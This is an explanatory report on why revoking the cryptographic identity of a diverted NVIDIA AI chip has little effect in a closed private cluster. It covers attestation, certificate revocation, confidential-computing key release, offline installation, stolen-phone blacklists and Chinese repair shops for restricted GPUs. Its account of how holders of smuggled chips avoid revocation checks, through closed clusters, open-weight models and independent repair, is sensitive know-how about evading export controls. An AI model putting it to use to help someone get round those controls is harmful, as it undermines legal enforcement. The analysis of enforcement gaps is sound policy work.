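# Why revoking a diverted AI chip's identity does not stop it in a closed private cluster

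## What does it mean to revoke an AI chip's identity?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best-known examples are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) made by the American company NVIDIA. The United States controls exports of the most capable AI chips, so a seller may need a licence to ship them to certain countries or customers. Some chips are diverted, meaning that they reach a place or holder their export authorisation did not allow. Smugglers may have carried them across a border, or a lawful first buyer may have resold them.

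Recent accelerators also have a cryptographic identity. Each chip holds a unique secret key, and the manufacturer signs a statement vouching for that key. Revoking the identity means withdrawing the statement. Website certificates, which long predate AI chips, work the same way. A manufacturer that learns a chip has been diverted can revoke its identity, but the effect depends on who checks the identity and what they can withhold if the check fails.

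### From the factory to the relying party

Every NVIDIA H100, a GPU that reached the market in late 2022, leaves production with a unique private key "burned into the fuses", according to *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by the vendor Edgeless Systems. These fuses are tiny elements that the factory can set once and nobody can reset. Anyone can use the matching public key to check signatures the chip makes with its private key.

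A public key does not by itself identify its owner. NVIDIA's certificate authority, the part of the company that issues certificates, therefore signs a statement that binds this public key to this particular chip. That statement is the device certificate. The issuing service is called NVIDIA Device Identity Services, which NVIDIA describes as "a PKI for NVIDIA devices". A PKI, or public-key infrastructure, is the system of keys, certificates and authorities that lets strangers check one another's signatures.

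The device certificate sits at the end of a chain. For the security chip in one of its network switches, NVIDIA describes a root authority that certifies an intermediate authority, which certifies an authority at each manufacturing facility, which certifies the device. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, a GPU's chain must contain exactly five certificates, and the check fails if the issuer has revoked any of them. So NVIDIA could in principle revoke a single chip's certificate, or revoke one higher up and make the check fail for every chip below it.

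NVIDIA built its identity checks for confidential computing, a mode that shields data and code from whoever runs the host machine. When an H100 starts in this mode, it records measurements, which are short fingerprints of its firmware and security-relevant settings. On request, it puts these measurements in a report and signs it. The request includes a nonce, a number used only once, which the report must repeat so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. This signed report of the chip's identity and the state of its firmware and settings is called an attestation.

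*Creating the First Confidential GPUs*, by the NVIDIA engineers Dhanuskodi, Guha and colleagues (2023), explains that measuring every register and all of the memory for an attestation would be impractical, so they measure a selection of the registers that matter most for security. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists everything a check of a GPU can report, has entries for the hardware model, the driver and firmware versions, the debugging state and the certificates, but none for the chip's location or owner. A smuggled H100 in good order therefore produces the same kind of attestation as a lawful one. NVIDIA has to learn of the diversion from some other source, and find out which chip was diverted, before it can revoke the chip's identity.

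The attestation goes to a verifier, the software or service that checks it. NVIDIA offers a tool that compares the chip's measurements with "golden measurements", the reference values it publishes for its drivers and firmware. A verifier also checks the attestation's signature, its chain of certificates, and whether the issuer has revoked any of those certificates. The verifier can run on the holder's own machine or as a remote service. NVIDIA operates one such service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service.

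Other companies also run verifiers, but these still depend on NVIDIA. According to Intel (2026), its Intel Trust Authority service checks a server's processor itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and it issues no result if NVIDIA's service is down. Customers can choose a local verifier instead, but it still fetches reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. The manufacturer is therefore the source of revocation information wherever the check runs.

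The last role is the relying party, the standard term for whoever grants or refuses something based on the verifier's result. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives an example close to AI. It is a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. In the example, a manufacturer wants to keep its machine-learning model secret, even from the customers who run it. Its server, the relying party, releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device that has passed attestation.

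Birkholz and colleagues also allow one entity to play several roles. NVIDIA's local verifier acts as both verifier and relying party, on a machine that the chip's holder may well control. This arrangement serves a user who wants to know whether the GPU is genuine and untampered with. Someone who knowingly bought a smuggled chip has much less reason than such a user to act on a bad result.

Most of this account rests on NVIDIA's own documents. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an outside study, reports that the system is proprietary and has no public specifications, so its description had to be assembled from scattered sources. The roles and the messages between them are well documented, but what happens inside the chip is harder to check independently.

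### How the issuer publishes a revocation

An issuer has two usual ways to tell verifiers that it has revoked a certificate. The older is a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list of withdrawn certificates that the issuer updates from time to time. Verifiers download the list and check it for the certificate they are verifying. According to a US defence security rule reproduced by STIG Viewer (2024), a verifier with a locally stored list can keep checking certificates when its network connection fails, but lists can grow large and take up computing resources.

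The second way, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), is preferred under the same rule because it is fast and gives the most current status. The verifier sends a query about one certificate to a responder, a server that the issuer runs or authorises, and receives a signed answer. Under the standard, *X.509 Internet Public Key Infrastructure Online Certificate Status Protocol* (Santesson, Myers and colleagues, 2013), the verifier suspends acceptance of the certificate until the answer arrives.

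The responder can give three answers. "Good" means, at a minimum, that the issuer has not revoked any certificate with that serial number that is still within its validity period, though the issuer may never have issued such a certificate. "Revoked" means that the verifier should reject the certificate. "Unknown" means that the responder has no information about the certificate, usually because another issuer issued it, and the verifier may then try another source, such as a CRL.

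A responder can also return an error, such as a request to try again later, and errors are unsigned, or the verifier may get no reply at all. A missing reply is not a revocation, so each verifier needs a policy for handling it. According to the general edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, NVIDIA's tools retry and, if the network problem persists, abort the verification with an error code. The chip then has no valid result to show, so a strict relying party rejects it as it would a revoked chip.

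NVIDIA uses OCSP for its GPUs. The service opened in July 2023 with certificates for the H100 and for its driver and firmware reference files. It added NVSwitch, the component that links GPUs to one another, in August 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*. A verifier may see an out-of-date status, although NVIDIA advertises the status as real-time. In the sample answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the status is "good" and the next update is due exactly one day later. Verifiers can also store answers for a set time, using a function in NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*. A verifier that relies on a stored answer may keep accepting a chip for a while after the issuer has revoked its certificate. It can prevent this by putting a fresh nonce in its query and requiring the same nonce in the reply.

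The relying party eventually sees a set of fields. One gives the OCSP answer as one of the three values above, and another gives NVIDIA's overall certificate status, which is "valid", "expired", "invalid" or "revoked". Expiry hardly matters for a GPU's own certificate. In a sample result that Intel published for two GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation, the device certificates run until 31 December 9999, while those for the driver and firmware reference files expire in 2027. A chip with such a device certificate will in practice keep its identity unless the issuer decides to revoke it.

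NVIDIA's documentation also mentions a hold. In the OCSP standard, a hold is one of the reasons an issuer can give for the answer "revoked", not a separate answer, and it marks the revocation as temporary. NVIDIA follows the same scheme but adds a warning message to the result when the reason is "CERT_HOLD". A hold could be useful in export enforcement because an issuer that only suspects diversion could place a chip on hold while it investigates, then lift the hold if the suspicion proves wrong. Each relying party decides under its own policy whether to reject the chip in the meantime.

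### Revoking and disabling

None of these steps changes the key in the chip's fuses, its firmware or the circuits that do the arithmetic. When NVIDIA revokes a device certificate, it changes a record on its own side. The responder then reports the certificate as revoked, the verifier passes this on, and a relying party that acts on it refuses the chip holder's request. This is more precisely called relying-party revocation, which means marking a certificate as no longer valid so that relying parties refuse the chip. It differs from disabling, which is an act on the chip that stops it working or slows it down.

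NVIDIA's instructions suggest that revoking a certificate does not itself stop a GPU. When a check finds a revoked certificate in a GPU's chain, NVIDIA advises the user to stop using the affected hardware or software and replace it. That advice would be unnecessary if revocation had already stopped the device. The remote service responds to a revoked certificate with an error code and an empty result, which have an effect only if the recipient acts on them.

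Revoking an AI chip's identity is like cancelling a bank card. The bank tells shops and cash machines to refuse the card, but the card itself is unchanged. This works against a thief because a bank card is useful only if others accept it. An AI chip can do valuable work without anyone else accepting it, so if the thief already has the model and the data, the revoked identity may never be checked.

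A message can change what a device does if the device contains a component built to act on it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer, housed in a protected part of a machine, that forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results about the machine's health. The timer is meant to counter hostile software, which can block a reboot to keep updates out. But it also places a relying party inside the device with power over it, which a certificate alone does not do.

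On-chip enforcement is any mechanism in the chip or its firmware that limits or stops the chip's work, such as a signed licence that expires unless someone renews it. External enforcement is refusal, inspection, seizure or punishment by people and systems outside the chip. Relying-party revocation is a form of external enforcement.

### Closed clusters and air gaps

AI developers usually link many chips into a cluster, and the effect of revoking a diverted chip's identity depends on the cluster it is in. In a closed cluster, the owner holds the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data and software the cluster needs, and doesn't depend on any outside party that checks chip identity. An air-gapped cluster has no network connection to the outside. A cluster can be either without being the other, though people often confuse the two.

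Suppose a company trains a model on its own data, keeps the weights on its own disks, and sells access over the internet. Customers send questions and receive text, but they never request an attestation from the GPUs that produced it. If the company's suppliers don't request one either, the cluster is closed, although it is not air-gapped.

A cluster can be air-gapped without being closed. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a system that customers install on their own premises to store copies of NVIDIA's reference values and OCSP (certificate status) data. NVIDIA recommends it for air-gapped systems, among others, and access requires an agreement with NVIDIA. Suppose a laboratory with no outside connection uses Trust Outpost and runs a model on loan from a developer. The developer supplied the weights in encrypted form, under terms that release the key only to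 GPUs in good standing. The laboratory's cluster is not closed, because it needs status data that originates with NVIDIA and a key that the developer's terms withhold from a revoked chip.

If NVIDIA revoked a GPU in each place, the laboratory could lose the use of its model once new status data arrived, even though the building has no network cable. The company with the permanent internet connection would keep answering its customers.

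## What happens when a revoked chip is switched on in a closed cluster?

As far as the public documentation shows, a GPU with a revoked certificate starts like any other. When a modern GPU restarts after a power cut, a repair or a software update, it goes through several security checks before it accepts work. These checks cover the firmware the chip is about to run, and none is documented as checking whether NVIDIA has revoked the chip's certificate.

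### Starting in ordinary mode

Confidential computing is off in ordinary mode. It shields data from whoever runs the host, so an owner who runs its own models on its own machines has little need for it and may never turn it on.

When a Hopper GPU, such as the H100, or a newer Blackwell GPU receives power, a small processor inside it called the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts immediately. The FSP runs code from read-only memory inside the GPU and works independently of the server's main processor, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the H100's start-up, partly from intercepted messages between the chip and the software that controls it. Citing an NVIDIA engineer's account, the paper reports that the read-only code checks the FSP's firmware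 before the FSP is fully running, and that on some boards a separate security chip also checks it.

The server then loads the driver, the software through which its operating system controls the GPU. The driver waits for the FSP to finish starting up, then sends it a message containing the memory address of the next piece of firmware, that firmware's fingerprint, a public key, a signature and some start-up settings. The FSP verifies the signature and starts the firmware, which in turn verifies and loads the larger program that manages the GPU. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA typically ships these pieces with the driver, so a server that already has the driver on its disk does not have to download them.

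All of these checks establish that NVIDIA signed the firmware. The chip can run signed firmware without checking whether NVIDIA has revoked its identity. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the driver's message includes neither the device certificate nor its status, and no step in the documented sequence sends a request over the network. The older Ampere generation divides the work differently, but the kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* also describes a check of firmware and no check of revocation status.

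Finally, the operator starts a training job. The training software reads the data and any existing weights from the cluster's own storage, and the driver passes the work to the GPU. NVIDIA offers attestation for GPUs in ordinary mode too, but the operator has to install and run it. If nobody does, the whole job can run without anyone checking the chip's revocation status.

This account depends on incomplete documents. Much of the firmware is closed, and the kernel documentation warns that its details may change. An undocumented check is therefore possible, but it could hardly need a connection. *NVIDIA NIM*, a guide from the AI software company DataRobot, covers running NVIDIA's inference software in clusters with no direct internet access. GPUs that had to contact NVIDIA before they would work would be useless there. A GPU could still be checked against data already on the machine, such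 as a list of revoked chips packaged with a driver, but none of these sources describes such a check.

### Starting in confidential-computing mode

Confidential computing adds a step before a GPU accepts workloads, but this step does not lock out a revoked chip. Someone must mark the GPU as ready, which passing attestation does not do automatically. According to NVIDIA, the user or the control plane (the software that manages the machines) "must explicitly set the Ready state".

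Attestation normally comes first. The verifier runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the server's processor encrypts so that the host cannot read it. As Gu and colleagues describe the process, the verifier collects two of the five certificates from the GPU and the other three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one. It then checks the signatures and queries NVIDIA's OCSP service for the certificates' status.

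That query is the only documented step in either start-up that checks revocation status. The verifier makes the query, and the GPU only supplies evidence. If the certificates pass, the verifier checks the GPU's signed report and gives the user a result. Gu and colleagues write that the user "can choose" to move the GPU into the ready state.

A failed attestation therefore affects the GPU only if the person or software that sets its ready state acts on the result. NVIDIA's *Installation*, a guide to its verifier, describes letting the verifier set the state as an option that requires administrator rights on the machine. Google Cloud's *Verify Confidential Computing is enabled on GPUs* tells users to set the state themselves after each reboot and lists no attestation result as a precondition. NVIDIA elsewhere calls attestation "the gatekeeper" for confidential-computing modes, which fits a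 customer whose control plane marks a GPU as ready only after it passes. In a closed cluster, the owner writes that rule and can change it.

The data at stake belongs to the user, so it is reasonable to let the user decide whether to trust a GPU with it. A user who ignores a bad result puts their own data at risk. NVIDIA did not design the ready state to protect the company or a government from the GPU's owner.

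### When the verifier cannot reach NVIDIA

Even the local verifier needs NVIDIA's cloud services to run the check, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*. At a site with no outside connection, the verifier's requests time out and the verification ends in an error.

NVIDIA's remote service returns one error code when it can't reach the OCSP service and another when a certificate has been revoked, but neither error changes what the GPU does. In ordinary mode a job keeps running, and in confidential-computing mode the GPU waits until someone sets the ready state.

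A timeout also wouldn't help NVIDIA identify diverted chips, because a lawful GPU in a disconnected laboratory produces the same timeout as a smuggled one.

Lawful sites that want checks to work offline can store the status data themselves, for example with NVIDIA's Trust Outpost. Customers get this system through an attestation subscription, according to NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*, so NVIDIA already deals with the sites that use it.

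*Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment*, from Anjuna, a company that sells confidential-computing software, describes a similar arrangement for AMD's server processors. The operator downloads AMD's certificate revocation list on a connected machine and loads it into the verifier by hand. The verifier rejects a list that AMD did not sign, that is older than the one already stored, or that is past its renewal date. By default, it also stops accepting a stored list after 24 hours, although the operator can choose to rely on AMD's renewal date alone. If the verifier has no current list, it fails the attestation.

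Revocation checking works well for an operator who wants to know about revocations. But the operator brings in the revocation lists, sets their age limit and has an emergency override that suspends checking. AMD cannot push a new list into a closed cluster, and an operator who doesn't want one has no reason to fetch it.

Stored status data also cannot show revocations that happen after it was issued. An OCSP answer gives a certificate's status as of when the issuer's responder signed the answer. NVIDIA's sample "good" answer is dated 05:56 GMT on 11 September 2024, with the next update due a day later. If NVIDIA had revoked that certificate at noon on the 11th, a stored copy of the answer would still read "good" and its signature would still be valid, because NVIDIA could not alter a file on someone else's disk.

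The length of the gap depends on how long the verifier keeps the answer. The caching function in NVIDIA's client keeps it until the user's time limit or the next-update time, whichever comes first. In the example, a verifier using that function could accept the revoked chip for almost 18 hours. After that it would need a new answer, which it could not get without a connection or a local supply of answers. The old answer would still be good evidence of the chip's status on the morning of 11 September, but not at any later time.

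### Four conditions for revocation to have an effect

Revoking a diverted chip's identity costs its holder something only if four conditions hold together:

1. The holder needs something from another party, such as a decryption key, a service or a customer's business.
2. That party demands attestation before it will provide this.
3. The party, or the verifier it uses, checks the current status of the certificate.
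4. The party refuses if the result is bad.

No published paper seems to state this whole argument, though several sources support parts of it. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the hardware security standards body Trusted Computing Group, comes closest. It explains that a verifier needs privileges to grant or withhold, and that attestation has no effect on security if the results go into a log that nobody checks. Birkholz and colleagues separate the verifier from the relying party, which explains how a check can happen without leading to a refusal. The third condition follows from how OCSP responses become outdated. None of these sources applies its point to diverted chips.

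Each of these conditions can fail on its own. A model developer might demand attestation but accept a revocation status from last month. A company that rents GPUs might run every check, learn that the certificate has been revoked, and keep using the chip because moving its work would delay a project. In both cases NVIDIA has revoked the certificate correctly, but the chip's holder loses nothing.

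All four can also hold. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, for example, describes a set-up in which a separate authority releases decryption keys and the site gets its verification data from NVIDIA or from a local store. If that authority requires current revocation status and refuses revoked chips, the holder loses only what the authority withholds. A GPU that cannot obtain the key to a borrowed model can still train or run a model that the holder owns.

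In a closed cluster, the argument's first two conditions don't hold. The owner may buy electricity, repairs and internet access from outside, but none of the suppliers it depends on asks for an attestation. If the owner runs attestation for its own purposes, it operates the machine, controls the verifier and is the relying party. It can choose to refuse its own revoked GPU, but nobody can force it to.

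Some owners would refuse to use a revoked chip. A company that bought second-hand GPUs in good faith might want to know that NVIDIA had revoked them, so that it could demand its money back. Revocation could therefore make diverted chips harder to sell to honest buyers and lower their price. This benefit is plausible but depends on buyers checking, and revocation does not stop a holder who knew the chips were diverted when it bought them.

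The argument is largely true by definition, since a closed cluster is one that does not depend on anybody who checks for revocation. It establishes what revocation does in such a cluster, but not how many diverted chips are in one. It also applies only to chips as NVIDIA documents them today. If a chip could not run without a renewed permission, no outside party would need to refuse it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes licences of this kind, even for air-gapped chips.

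### A cluster that is online but never checked

Revoking a chip's identity has no effect until someone queries NVIDIA's OCSP service and acts on the answer. A permanent internet connection puts that service within a cluster's reach, but doesn't by itself make the cluster vulnerable to revocation. Even if the cluster serves thousands of customers, they are the only outsiders with an obvious reason to check a chip's status and act on it.

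Most customers are badly placed to check a GPU's identity. The text a chatbot customer receives carries no signature from the GPU that produced it. A customer who rents a whole GPU and runs programs on it is better placed, but may still be unable to check. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, describe a tenant who receives a model name, a region and a price from the provider and has to take them on trust. They report that many rented GPUs give an ordinary tenant no access to the manufacturer's attestation, but they do not count how many, and their own tests covered five rented GPUs.

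One of the five was a B200, a Blackwell GPU that they describe as having no confidential-computing path. Intel lists the B200 among the GPUs its attestation service supports, so the obstacle was presumably how the provider offered the machine, not the chip. A provider that knows its GPUs are diverted has an extra reason to offer them without confidential computing.

Alpay and Alpay propose a substitute that needs no help from the manufacturer. The tenant runs a program that measures how long each part of the GPU takes to reach different regions of its memory. The pattern of delays identifies the individual chip, and it barely changed during a six-hour run under full load. The tenant can also estimate the chip's location from how long signals take to travel between the machine and known points on the internet. For the B200, measurements from 168 such points placed the machine within 44 kilometres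 of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false locations the researchers tried.

This method could expose a provider that lied about where its GPUs were, and such a lie might be a sign of diversion. But the method doesn't use the chip's certificate, so the tenant can't use it to find out whether NVIDIA has revoked that certificate. It also needs the provider's cooperation. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that a host with physical control can refuse to run the program, cut the power or avoid the services the measurement relies on.

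The company that runs such a cluster could therefore learn that a chip has been revoked, but nobody both checks for revocation and can penalise the company for it. A cluster is vulnerable to revocation when it depends on someone who checks whether its chips have been revoked, whether or not it has an outside connection.

Revocation would matter more if a large customer began to insist on attestation with current revocation status. The company could then lose that customer and earn less from the chips. But the GPUs would compute as well as before, and the company could still use them for its own research or for customers that don't require attestation.

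### What happened with stolen phones

Mobile networks have tried something similar for decades. Every phone has a serial number, called an IMEI, which it transmits when it registers with a network. The network can look up this number in an equipment register with three lists: white for phones in good standing, grey for phones to track and black for phones to block. The Register (2002) wrote that a blacklisted phone would never work on a network that had implemented the equipment register. A network that does not check the blacklist would not use it to block the phone.

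Recent cases suggest that this limit matters. London's Metropolitan Police gave Apple the details of more than 4,000 iPhones stolen in a single year. According to *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts*, 84 per cent of them later connected to Apple's network, and 80 per cent of those, or about two thirds of the sample, did so from abroad. Algeria accounted for the largest share, followed by China.

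In *Three plead guilty following major Met mobile phone theft investigation*, the police report that one group trafficked up to 40,000 stolen phones from the UK to China in 2024 and 2025. According to a press report summarised on Slashdot, a phone blocked in London can still sell in China, for up to $5,000, because Chinese network operators do not subscribe to the international blacklist.

These figures don't isolate the effect of blacklisting. The police sample doesn't show how many of the phones were blacklisted, and a phone that contacts Apple might be using Wi-Fi rather than a mobile network. Thieves may also export phones for other reasons, such as a higher price or a lower risk of arrest. The evidence is consistent with stolen phones moving to places where nobody checks the blacklist, but it doesn't prove that they move because of blacklisting.

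Comparing AI chips with phones probably makes revocation look more effective than it is. A phone needs a mobile network for much of what its owner wants from it, so an operator that checks the blacklist can withhold a valuable service. But the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, notes that blocking by the networks is ineffective when a phone uses Wi-Fi. A GPU in a closed cluster does all of its work without depending on an outside network that could block it.

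The proposed remedies for phones follow the same logic. The GSMA wants countries to share data on stolen devices, which would lead more networks to refuse them. It also supports built-in security features that make a stolen phone useless even on Wi-Fi. The Metropolitan Police have asked Apple and Google to block phones that users report as lost or stolen. Phone owners in any country are likely to want those companies' services, so a block could affect a phone even where the local network ignores the blacklist.

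## What does a closed cluster still need from outside?

Every cluster needs things from outside, and its owner may have to give up some of them to make it closed. How much revocation hurts the owner therefore depends on which suppliers check a chip's identity and how good the alternatives to those suppliers are.

| Need | Usual supplier | Check on the chip today | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware and drivers | Chip manufacturer | None in the documented offline installation | Copies stored on site |
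| Software licences | Chip manufacturer | Serial number, for some bundled software | Open-source software |
| Proprietary weights | Model developer | Attestation, if the developer demands it | Open-weight models, or the owner's own |
| Data | The owner, public sources, data sellers | None, unless the data's owner demands attestation | Other data |
| Spare parts and repair | Chip manufacturer, under warranty | Manufacturer refuses restricted products | Independent repairers, spare chips |
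| Vendor support | Chip manufacturer | Manufacturer says it refuses diverted systems | Own engineers, local firms |
| Paying customers | The market | Few customers can check | Customers who don't ask, or the owner's own use |

### Drivers, firmware and licences

NVIDIA supplies the firmware and drivers for its GPUs, usually in one package. A cluster can install them with NVIDIA's GPU Operator, a program that prepares each server for GPU work and normally downloads what it needs from the internet. For sites with restricted access or no outside connection, NVIDIA explains how to copy the software to servers inside the site and install it from there. None of the steps involves checking a GPU's certificate or serial number. AMD's *Air-gapped Installation Guide* describes a similar procedure for AMD's accelerators.

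Once the software files are on site, the owner can reinstall them as often as necessary. An owner who never downloads newer versions misses later security fixes and may eventually find that a new model needs them. Revoking the chip's certificate doesn't cause these gradual losses, because the download doesn't depend on the certificate.

Licences come closer to a real identity check. NVIDIA licenses NVIDIA AI Enterprise, a bundle of AI software and technical support, per GPU. Some GPUs, including the PCIe and NVL versions of the H100, come with a five-year subscription. According to NVIDIA, the subscription is tied to the specific card and starts 90 days after the board ships to the server maker. To activate it, the owner has to register the GPU's serial number with NVIDIA.

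NVIDIA could refuse to activate a serial number that it knows belongs to a diverted GPU. It would then be a relying party, but it would be checking a serial number rather than an attestation, so it could refuse whether or not it had revoked the device certificate.

On a machine without virtualisation, the driver runs standard GPU programs without this subscription, according to Rafay, a company that sells software for managing GPU clusters. An owner without the subscription would lose certain packaged software and contractual support, but could still run models with open-source programs such as vLLM.

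NVIDIA uses a licence server for its vGPU drivers, which divide a GPU among several virtual machines. Customers can run that server on their own premises or use a licence file stored on a machine with no network connection. But NVIDIA states that its enterprise software runs even without a valid connection to the licence server, so that connection problems don't disrupt users. The server mainly helps administrators count how many licences they need.

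### Weights on loan from a developer

Proprietary weights are the strongest case for revocation, because a developer can keep control of them even after they are on someone else's disks.

Developers of the most capable models usually keep the weights and sell access over the internet. That protects the weights, but customers have to send their data to the developer. Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, would rather run the model on their own machines. The owner of the machines could then steal the weights, which NVIDIA describes as the biggest risk for model providers.

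NVIDIA has published a reference design, a plan for others to adapt, that is meant to satisfy both sides. It is titled *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines* and was last updated in June 2026. The customer runs the machines, and the developer supplies weights that the customer cannot read.

According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer first encrypts the weights, builds the virtual machine that will run them, and writes the rules for releasing the decryption key. The developer then places the key and the rules in a key-management system on the customer's premises. When the customer starts the virtual machine, its processor, GPU and software must all pass attestation before the key-management system sends the key into the machine's protected memory. The machine then decrypts the weights there and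 starts answering requests.

The verifier rejects a machine if any of its "collateral" (the certificates and reference data that support the evidence) has been revoked. Collateral presumably includes the GPU's device certificate.

This differs from when an owner checks its own GPU and may ignore a bad result. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the developer controls the policy for the model's key, while the customer controls the infrastructure and its availability. The customer can turn the machine off but can't make the system release the key. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* similarly says that the host can run the service but can't read the model.

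Losing the key stops the service at its next start. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists tests that a customer should run before relying on the system. In one, the developer disables the key, and decryption should fail during start-up so that the service does not run. In another, some of the collateral is missing or out of date, and attestation should fail before the system releases any key.

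The test with outdated collateral matters for air-gapped sites because it shows that a customer relying on stored collateral can't avoid news of a revocation indefinitely by refusing to import more. The stored collateral expires, and the model then fails to start. This works much like an expiring licence for the weights, but it doesn't affect the chip.

Red Hat, a business software company, published a similar set-up for its own platform in May 2026. Its key service sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's remote attestation service and, under the default policy, releases a secret only if both the processor and the GPU pass. Red Hat also supports GPUs in ordinary mode and requires no attestation for them, so an owner can run the same cluster software with a GPU that nobody checks.

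Suppose a company runs a developer's model on GPUs that, unknown to the developer, were diverted. NVIDIA discovers the diversion and revokes the GPUs' certificates. A model already in memory may keep running for a while, since the documented failure occurs at start-up. After the next restart, the verifier detects the revocation and the decryption key is not released, so the company can't use the encrypted weights it has stored. This case meets all four conditions for revocation to have an effect.

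The company's GPUs still work, however. It can delete the encrypted weights and load another model the same afternoon.

Three further limits apply. A reference design shows what developers could do but doesn't show how many do it. A developer that learns of the diversion can disable the key without waiting for NVIDIA, so revocation helps most when the developer doesn't know where the chips came from. And a developer that won't do business with a particular buyer never sends it the weights, so that buyer has no proprietary model from that developer to lose through revocation.

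### Models that anyone can download

The main substitute is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The weights arrive unencrypted, so there is no key to withhold. The developer can stop offering the download but can't remove copies that people already have.

Running a language model without an internet connection is routine. NVIDIA's *Air-Gap Deployment*, a guide to its software for serving language models, describes how to do it. The operator downloads the model and prepares it for transfer on a machine with internet access, and can then move the files to the isolated machine on a USB drive. The isolated machine loads the files from local storage and runs the model with no outbound connection and no access credentials. The download may require an account, but an account identifies a user and not the GPU that will run the model.

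Open-weight models are less capable than the best proprietary ones, and the size of the gap determines how much a borrower loses when a developer withholds its key. Suppose, for illustration, that the best open-weight model matches the best proprietary model from eight months earlier. A cluster that loses its proprietary model would then fall back eight months. New open-weight releases would move it forward again, and it would remain about eight months behind the best proprietary models as long as the lag stays the same.

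Even a short lag hurts some owners. A company competing to write software or find security flaws may need the best model available, and may lose customers if it offers anything less. A company that sorts documents or translates routine text would hardly notice the lag. A laboratory that trains its own models from scratch loses nothing it uses when a chip's identity is revoked.

NVIDIA presents open weights as the established way to run a model in an environment the customer controls. It says that access to a model over the internet protects the developer's weights, open weights protect the customer's data, and confidential computing protects both. Someone with diverted chips who wants privacy can already get it by running open weights.

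Data is even easier to obtain without a check. The cluster's owner may have collected it through its business, copied it from public websites or bought it from a data seller. The owner then has the files, and no supplier can take them back when NVIDIA revokes a GPU's identity.

One possible exception is data that its owners release only to attested hardware. For example, a group of hospitals might let an outside company train a model on patient records, but only inside a confidential virtual machine that has passed attestation. If the hospitals also checked the GPU's current revocation status, a revoked GPU could not receive the records. The company would then depend on the hospitals' check, so its cluster would not be closed. The company could close the cluster again by training on other data, though it might find nothing comparable.

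### NVIDIA's case against smuggled systems

NVIDIA argues that diverted chips are a bad investment whatever their technical condition. KrASIA's *Nvidia disavows support for smuggled chips* reports the company's July 2025 response to claims that a billion dollars' worth of its chips had entered China despite the export rules. NVIDIA called data centres built from smuggled chips a "losing proposition" and said it does not support unauthorised hardware.

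NVIDIA has repeated the argument since. In March 2026, after prosecutors brought a case over diverted servers, it stated that it provides no service or support for such systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. In a later statement, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*, NVIDIA said that smuggled GPUs would not get updates either. In June 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called smuggled chips a "dead end". The Next Web (2026) interpreted the phrase as both a reassurance to Washington and a warning to buyers, but doubted whether it would reach the brokers in between.

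Large clusters are complicated and constantly develop faults. A lawful owner can call NVIDIA's engineers, who know the hardware best, and can exchange a faulty GPU under warranty. An owner without that help has to find faults alone, and expensive machines may sit idle in the meantime. If they sit idle long enough, renting lawful chips elsewhere would have been cheaper.

The claim about updates is harder to accept. NVIDIA would need a way to recognise a smuggled GPU when somebody downloads a driver, and its offline installation instructions include no such check. NVIDIA can refuse support more easily, because customers who ask for help must identify themselves and the failed product.

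Other companies repair chips that NVIDIA won't. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes about a dozen small companies in China that repair advanced NVIDIA GPUs, mostly H100s. One Shenzhen company had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. Its co-owner said it was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month. It tested repaired chips in a room that could hold 256 servers, under conditions like those in a customer's data centre, and charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800) per GPU.

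Another Shenzhen company had moved from renting out GPUs to repairing them. It said it could repair up to 200 a month and charged around 10 per cent of a GPU's original price. Such firms test software, repair fans, trace faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts.

Buying, selling and repairing these GPUs is legal in China, according to BNN Bloomberg, so repairers don't have to hide from local authorities. They also have no reason to ask whether NVIDIA has revoked a chip, because customers pay them to get a broken GPU working.

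The figures cover the summer of 2025 and come from two unnamed businesses that have an incentive to overstate their workload. Some of the chips they repaired may not have been diverted, because NVIDIA sold the A100 legally in China for about two years before the United States restricted it in 2022. But there is good evidence that the repair trade exists, and the involvement of a dozen companies suggests that owners still value the equipment.

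Restricted GPUs arrive in limited numbers and have no warranty, so owners would rather repair them than throw them away, Anton Shilov reports in Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs*. Some faults are beyond repair, such as a cracked chip or the separation of the layer that connects the chip to its memory, but he describes these as relatively rare.

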